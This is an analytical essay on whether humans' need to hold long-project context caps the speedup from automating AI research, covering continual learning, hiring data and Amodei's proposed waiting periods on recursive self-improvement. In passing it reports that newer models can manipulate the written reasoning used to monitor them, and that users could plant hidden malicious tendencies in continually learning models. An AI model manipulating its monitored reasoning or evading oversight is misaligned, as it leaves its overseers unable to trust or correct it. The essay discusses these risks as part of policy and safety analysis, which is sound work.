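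Balepur, Oertel and their colleagues didn't tell participants that their understanding would be tested. This probably made AI look worse than it would for someone who knows she must carry the project's context. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments in which people who relied on an outside aid did worse on an unexpected memory test, but the disadvantage almost vanished when people were told about the test beforehand. A researcher who knows she will have to judge next month's results may take more care to learn from this month's. However, she also has far more to read than the students did, and no experiment has followed people through months of a real project.

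In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. They said AI helped them learn faster and work outside their usual fields, but some feared losing deeper technical competence or the ability to supervise AI well.

### Where new context carriers would come from

Companies also need new people to take over when the people who carry a project's context leave. Junior staff have traditionally learned a project by doing the kind of bounded tasks that agents now do. Wilmers and colleagues found that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and that the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April 2026 survey, around a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

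Anthropic probably still has more junior technical staff than it used to. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, notes that the company tripled in size in a year while the technical share of its workforce fell from 61% to 56%. If both changes happened over roughly the same period as the fall in the junior share, the number of junior technical employees rose by about 80%. The ratio of juniors to other technical staff fell from about 1:4 to about 1:6.

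AI may not fully explain the slowdown in junior hiring, since a company that has become famous can also attract more experienced applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, and adds that Anthropic might soon list on the stock market. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of the steps the company is taking for its staff directly addresses the slowdown.

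An experienced researcher from another company can also become a project's context carrier, and may learn the project faster than a junior would. One company can keep hiring people whom others have trained, but Hochstein points out that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually have no senior ones. The shortage would take years to develop, and would slow AI research only if projects still needed human context carriers by then.

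Small teams could cause the loss of project knowledge much sooner. If one researcher and her agents can do what once took a team of six, nobody else learns the project by working beside her. When she resigns, the agents can keep running experiments, but the project is dead in Naur's sense because nobody who understands it remains.

### Knowing less, or asking the agents

Perhaps people who direct agents need to know only the larger picture, as research managers do. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) observes that in software development no one person ever had to understand an entire system, as long as the team shared enough understanding to change it safely. Participants in a roundtable described in *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) expected agents to hold the engineering knowledge and people to know the organisation and its goals.

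Knowing a project only broadly works if whatever does the detailed work is reliable, or if someone else remembers the details. Programmers seldom read the machine code that compilers produce because it is so rarely wrong. A research manager can ignore most details because her researchers remember them and warn her when one becomes important. A person who directs short-horizon agents can't rely on such warnings. Most managers would consider the tuning of the older method a detail, but the 8% saving depended on whether it was done properly. Broad knowledge is probably enough for choosing between projects or setting a budget. It is less likely to be enough for judging a surprising result, unless the team has its agents always run checks such as tuning the older method.

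Agents might also explain the project whenever someone asks. At OpenAI, agents seem to have replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from colleagues at office hours. Software can also log every approach an agent tries, including the ones it abandons, and Naur's dead programs had no such record. Agents may therefore leave a better record of their work than people do.

An explanation can supply the missing context if the reasons are in the record and the person knows what to ask. In the invented project, the researcher never wrote down why the code caps the weight of old attempts, so an agent asked about the cap could offer a sensible reason but not the real one. Knowing what to ask may be even harder. Group B could have consulted group A about any part of the compiler, but didn't realise that its own proposals raised a question.

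Some teams have stopped trying to understand the code. A developer told Lyu and colleagues that when a bug appears in code that people can't follow, his team has AI diagnose and fix it, then reruns its tests. Lyu and colleagues think this works around the lack of understanding and makes the team more dependent on AI. The tests would also miss a fault like the unfair comparison behind the 8% saving.

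Explanations also take time to read and question. If good ones let the researcher absorb what used to be a week's progress in half an hour instead of two hours, the largest speedup she could keep up with would rise from 20-fold to 80-fold. That assumes she would learn as much in the half hour, which nobody has tested.

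## Whether a context barrier would be a lasting ceiling or a delay

People have to remember the project because agents keep so little from one task to the next. There would be a *hard context barrier* if agents couldn't hold or rebuild the context of a long project, however skilled they became at single tasks. If the barrier is permanent, people's working hours put a lasting ceiling on the pace of AI research. If research can remove it, the ceiling lasts only until somebody succeeds, and agents working under human direction could help that happen sooner.

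### The argument for a ceiling

The case for a permanent ceiling has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Good research decisions depend on context that takes months to build up.
2. Agents cannot hold that context or rebuild it.
3. Nobody can multiply human attention the way a company multiplies agents.
4. Nothing else can take the place of the context.
5. So research can go only a limited number of times faster, however good agents become at single tasks.

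Some research seems to need much less than months of context. In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of giving Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Project context matters most in choosing the problem and deciding what counts as success. Premise 1 therefore holds for part of research, which is enough to create a ceiling, though the ceiling could be high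 if that part is small.

The claim that agents can't hold context fits the agents of 2025 better than later ones. On the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. But an engineer took part in those sessions and could supply any missing context. In August 2026, Patel still argued in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that notes passed between sessions will never be enough. He was rejecting only that remedy, and the rest of the piece is about what will change once a better one works.

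Human attention is the hardest of these limits to dispute. MIT Sloan, the business school, describes a model by the economist Christian Catalini in which the cost of automation falls sharply while human checking stays flat, limited by biology and time. A company can hire more people, and ten new context carriers can run ten more projects even if they couldn't usefully share one. But companies were already hiring before agents arrived, so hiring at the same rate doesn't add to the speedup. A better objection is that an hour of attention can achieve more than it used to. If the time needed to check a result falls from 15 minutes to 5, a researcher can check three times as many results in the same hours. A ceiling based on this year's minutes per task may therefore be much too low for next year.

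Substitutes for human memory include rerunning a forgotten experiment and having software log every setting. With a human share of 20%, even an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 raises the limit from 5 to 25. A company could also reorganise its research so that less of it depends on anyone's memory. In his 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out that factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric generators until they rearranged the whole factory around electric power, which took 40 years. An AI company would probably be quicker. Still, reorganising the research wouldn't give an agent the standard of proof a team has agreed on, or the reasons for it, if nobody has recorded them.

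The four premises describe agents and people as they are now, but the conclusion is about all future research. Even if all four are true today, they limit the speedup only while they remain true.

### How a bounded speedup shortens the wait

Suppose removing the barrier would take four years of research at the pace before AI helped much. It would take two years at twice that pace and sixteen months at three times that pace. If AI can speed up only half of the work, doubling the pace of that half would still leave a total of three years, two for the slow half and one for the fast half.

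| Pace of the work that speeds up | All of the work speeds up | Half of the work speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 months | 36 months |
| 3 times | 16 months | 32 months |
| 10 times | 5 months | 26 months |

Some of the work would probably stay slow, because learning whether an agent can carry a project for eight months may require watching it for eight months. Replaying an old project from its records would be quicker, but those records lack the unwritten context that makes the problem hard.

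The relevant speed is the pace of algorithmic progress, since a better method is more likely to remove the barrier than a larger training run. By Greenblatt's formula, a limit of 5 on researcher uplift lets algorithmic progress go 2.4 times as fast, which would shorten the four years to 20 months. Even a limit of 2 would shorten them to 33 months.

Those figures hold only if research can keep up its faster pace, which is doubtful under a hard barrier. Researcher uplift stops growing once it reaches its limit, while faster research keeps using up the easier ideas. In the earlier illustration, each year of progress at the old pace makes the next step 1.5 times as hard, and hiring and new chips just offset this. Research that starts at twice the old pace would then slow to 1.3 times that pace by the time it is a year ahead of the old schedule, and it would never get more than about 20 months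 ahead. The four years of work would take two years and nine months. A problem that would have taken twenty years would still take more than eighteen, so for most purposes the barrier would be a ceiling.

Partial success could shorten the delay. If each year's worth of work lets people hand over more, the pace might rise from 2 times the original to 2.5, then 3, then 4. The four years' worth of work would then take about 18 months, leaving aside the effect of harder ideas.

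Applying any of these divisions to a published forecast would be a mistake, because the forecaster may already have allowed for faster research. Patel may have done so in 2025, when he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032.

### What would have to be true

A limited speedup would make the context barrier a delay rather than a lasting ceiling only if research can remove the barrier, the speedup applies to that research, and no equally strict barrier remains afterward.

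At least four developments might remove the context barrier. Longer inputs would have to hold months of a project's history, and the model would have to find the one sentence that matters. Written records would have to include the reasons and dead ends that people now leave out, and people or software would have to keep them up to date. A memory system, which saves notes and retrieves them later, would have to select what to save before anyone knows what will matter, and retrieve only the notes that apply to the current task. Training a model on a company's own records would have to add recent decisions to its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without erasing older knowledge, and often enough to keep up with the project.

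People disagree about how close the last of these is. *Continual learning* means that a model goes on learning from its work after its main training ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research puts continual learning in a model's weights closer than most people assume. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the start-up Engram wants to train a team's knowledge into a model so that it knows a company as well as an employee of several years does. This is still only a goal. Narayanan expected researchers in the field to be working on how a model could get better at a problem overnight, as people do when they sleep on it, but he found them mostly trying to stop models from forgetting. Preventing forgetting is necessary for carrying a project's context but probably not sufficient.

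Cost could also make the barrier last longer for some projects than for others. Patel estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 streams of text at once, and that a person running a private copy for a single stream might pay over a hundred times as much for computing. An AI company's staff and agents could easily generate enough streams to run one set of weights efficiently. But a separate set for a researcher with ten agents would be expensive, unless a small add-on to a shared model could hold what is specific to her project.

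For agents to help remove the context barrier, they must also speed up research on continual learning. They can write the code and run small experiments on forgetting, where results are easy to score. They will help less if the field first has to decide what good project memory is, or needs an idea unlike anything it has tried. Anthropic considers a future in which scaling up today's methods can't supply the missing judgement and progress depends on a new architecture. The company thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far kept improving, but it has no direct measure of an agent's ability to carry a project for months.

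The obstacles that would remain without the context barrier matter just as much. Suppose people do 20% of the work, so the limit on the speedup is 5. If they do three-quarters of that share only because agents lack context, removing the barrier raises the limit to 20. If they do only a quarter of it for that reason, the limit rises to 6.7, and the next obstacle might be research taste or a shortage of chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead at Anthropic, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI progress will increasingly be limited by confidence in monitoring, partly because newer models can manipulate the written reasoning that companies use to check on them.

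### What people expect

Patel and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagree about how serious a problem missing memory is, but neither treats it as permanent. Patel called it a huge problem in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Amodei was more optimistic and said in August 2025 that there was some evidence for his view. In November 2026 he wrote that AI could not yet build its own successors without human intervention and understanding but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An AI system that built its successor alone would have to carry the context of a very large project, so his statement implies that the barrier might not last long.

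Patel's latest piece gives no date for continual learning, but one of his older arguments may explain why he doesn't think it is imminent. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he observed that AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. A model that could learn as people do would pick up those skills on the job. It is reasonable to infer that in 2025 the companies did not expect to have such a model soon. Their spending is weaker evidence about how hard the problem is, since a company might pay for practice environments just to have something to sell in the meantime.

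OpenAI's plans imply that the context barrier would be overcome by March 2028, when its automated AI researcher is due. That system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input than today's agents need. To choose its own questions, it would have to know what the project has already tried. Counting from December 2026, that leaves about fifteen months before the deadline. If overcoming the barrier would have taken four years at the old pace, research on it would have to go more than three times as fast, unless the problem turns out to be easier than expected.

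Cotra expects acceleration to compound, because better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner. A naive extrapolation of this feedback from METR's finding of roughly doubled progress leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar projection by Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's index of its own research. In Todd's projection, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

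A hard context barrier would break these projections because the compounding Cotra describes needs researcher uplift to keep growing, and the barrier would stop that growth. The index could rise quickly while agents take over self-contained work, then slow down when mostly context-heavy work remains. The public data don't show such a slowdown yet, but at 26% in August, the index hadn't risen far enough for one to appear.

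Narayanan looked at the same index in September 2026 and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. AI already writes almost all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers and ship new versions only moderately faster. By default, he expects research to follow the same pattern. He predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the "interstitial tasks" in between, which are essential but hard to formalise. He also worries that more output won't mean more progress, because researchers who all use the same few models may end up with the same ideas.

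Narayanan could be right about all of this and research could still become very fast. If the work between tasks were 2% of the total, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 50 times. And work is often hard to specify because the agent lacks context. The researcher in the invented week needed half an hour for each brief mainly because she had to explain things that everyone on the project already knew. An agent that had spent eight months on the project would need only a sentence or two. So Narayanan's prediction depends partly on agents continuing to start each task without context. His other reason, that AI is much better at verifiable work than at creative work, would still apply if agents gained a memory. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI and foresees at least a year of rapid progress, but like Narayanan,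 he doesn't expect a fast takeoff.

### Keeping people in the role by choice

Even if agents could carry a project's context, a company or a government might decide that people should keep doing it. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good and that people need it to stay in control. He doesn't think they have to take part in every task, as long as the whole process has enough points where they can step in and companies invest in human understanding. He would regulate "full RSI", or full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors in a closed loop without people. He considers this a better target for regulation than computing power.

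OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. Pachocki wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research is less about achieving it than about doing so "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

How much this would slow research depends on how much of the work people keep. Suppose agents could do all of the work 30 times as fast as people, which is about the highest uplift for which Greenblatt trusts his formula. The table combines Amdahl's law with his conversion to overall speedup.

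| Share of the original work that people keep | Researcher uplift | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 23 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 12 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 2.4 |

If humans kept 5% of the work, researcher uplift would fall by more than half, but the overall speedup would fall by only about a third because progress also depends on chips. Progress that would take a year with full automation would take about 19 months.

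But 5% of the work is two hours for every 40-hour week of research at the old pace. In the earlier example, a researcher needed two hours to absorb that much progress, so she would have no time left to question it or decide anything. At 10% she would have four hours, and the overall speedup would be about half of what full automation allows. Arrangements that give her less time risk leaving her formally in charge of a project she no longer understands.

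Keeping people in the role also slows a company down more as agents get faster. A company that does this while its competitors don't will fall behind them, so the choice is much easier to sustain if it binds everyone.

How agents store project context also affects oversight. A person can read written records to see what context an agent has, but can't read it from the model's weights. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that changing weights also undermines existing safety methods, many of which assume a single fixed model. Patel similarly says that alignment research is almost entirely about making a frozen set of weights behave well. He asks how a company would stop users from planting a hidden malicious tendency in a model that learns from all of them. A research organisation that cared about oversight might therefore accept clumsier written memory even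 if training models on its records worked better.

### Amodei's waiting periods

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would slow the automation of research without assigning people any particular work. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build its next generation could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

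The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines possible legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself and may extend it. The Straits Times attributes the difference between 14 and 60 days to pressure from investors and competitors.

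The wait applies to one model after another, so it would delay later milestones more than earlier ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement in a model.

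Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. At about two days of delay per day of waiting, delaying superintelligence by a full year would take a wait of roughly six months. Both estimates are far shorter than Amodei's year or two, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is little extra evidence.

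Critics want much more than the 14-day commitment. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a precipice. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) likens the commitment to slowing to 85. Lifland welcomes the waiting periods as practice but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

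Waiting to use a new model slows a company's research least while people are still the bottleneck. Suppose people do 20% of the work, the current model does the rest ten times as fast as people did, and a new model would do it twenty times as fast. With the current model, research goes 3.6 times as fast as it did with people alone. With the new one it would go 4.2 times as fast, so waiting makes research 14% slower. If people did none of the work, waiting would halve the pace. Companies might therefore find a rule that requires waiting easy to accept now and harder to accept later, when it would do most to slow a closed loop in which AI does all the research.

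The waiting period could also help context carriers by giving them two or three months to catch up on what their agents had done before faster agents arrived. An estimate of days of delay doesn't include that benefit. Anthropic separately postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in Lifland's model. Yet Amodei credits the postponement with helping the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Researchers wouldn't have to use the waiting period to catch up, however, and could instead start more agents on the older model.

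Continual learning would make the rule harder to apply. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of a model's training, but a model that learned from its work every day would never finish training. Patel expects the line between training and deployment to disappear, and thinks monthly or quarterly inspections would then make more sense than checks at a single moment. Companies would also have a new reason to resist waiting, since the model would learn nothing about their projects while they kept it out of research.
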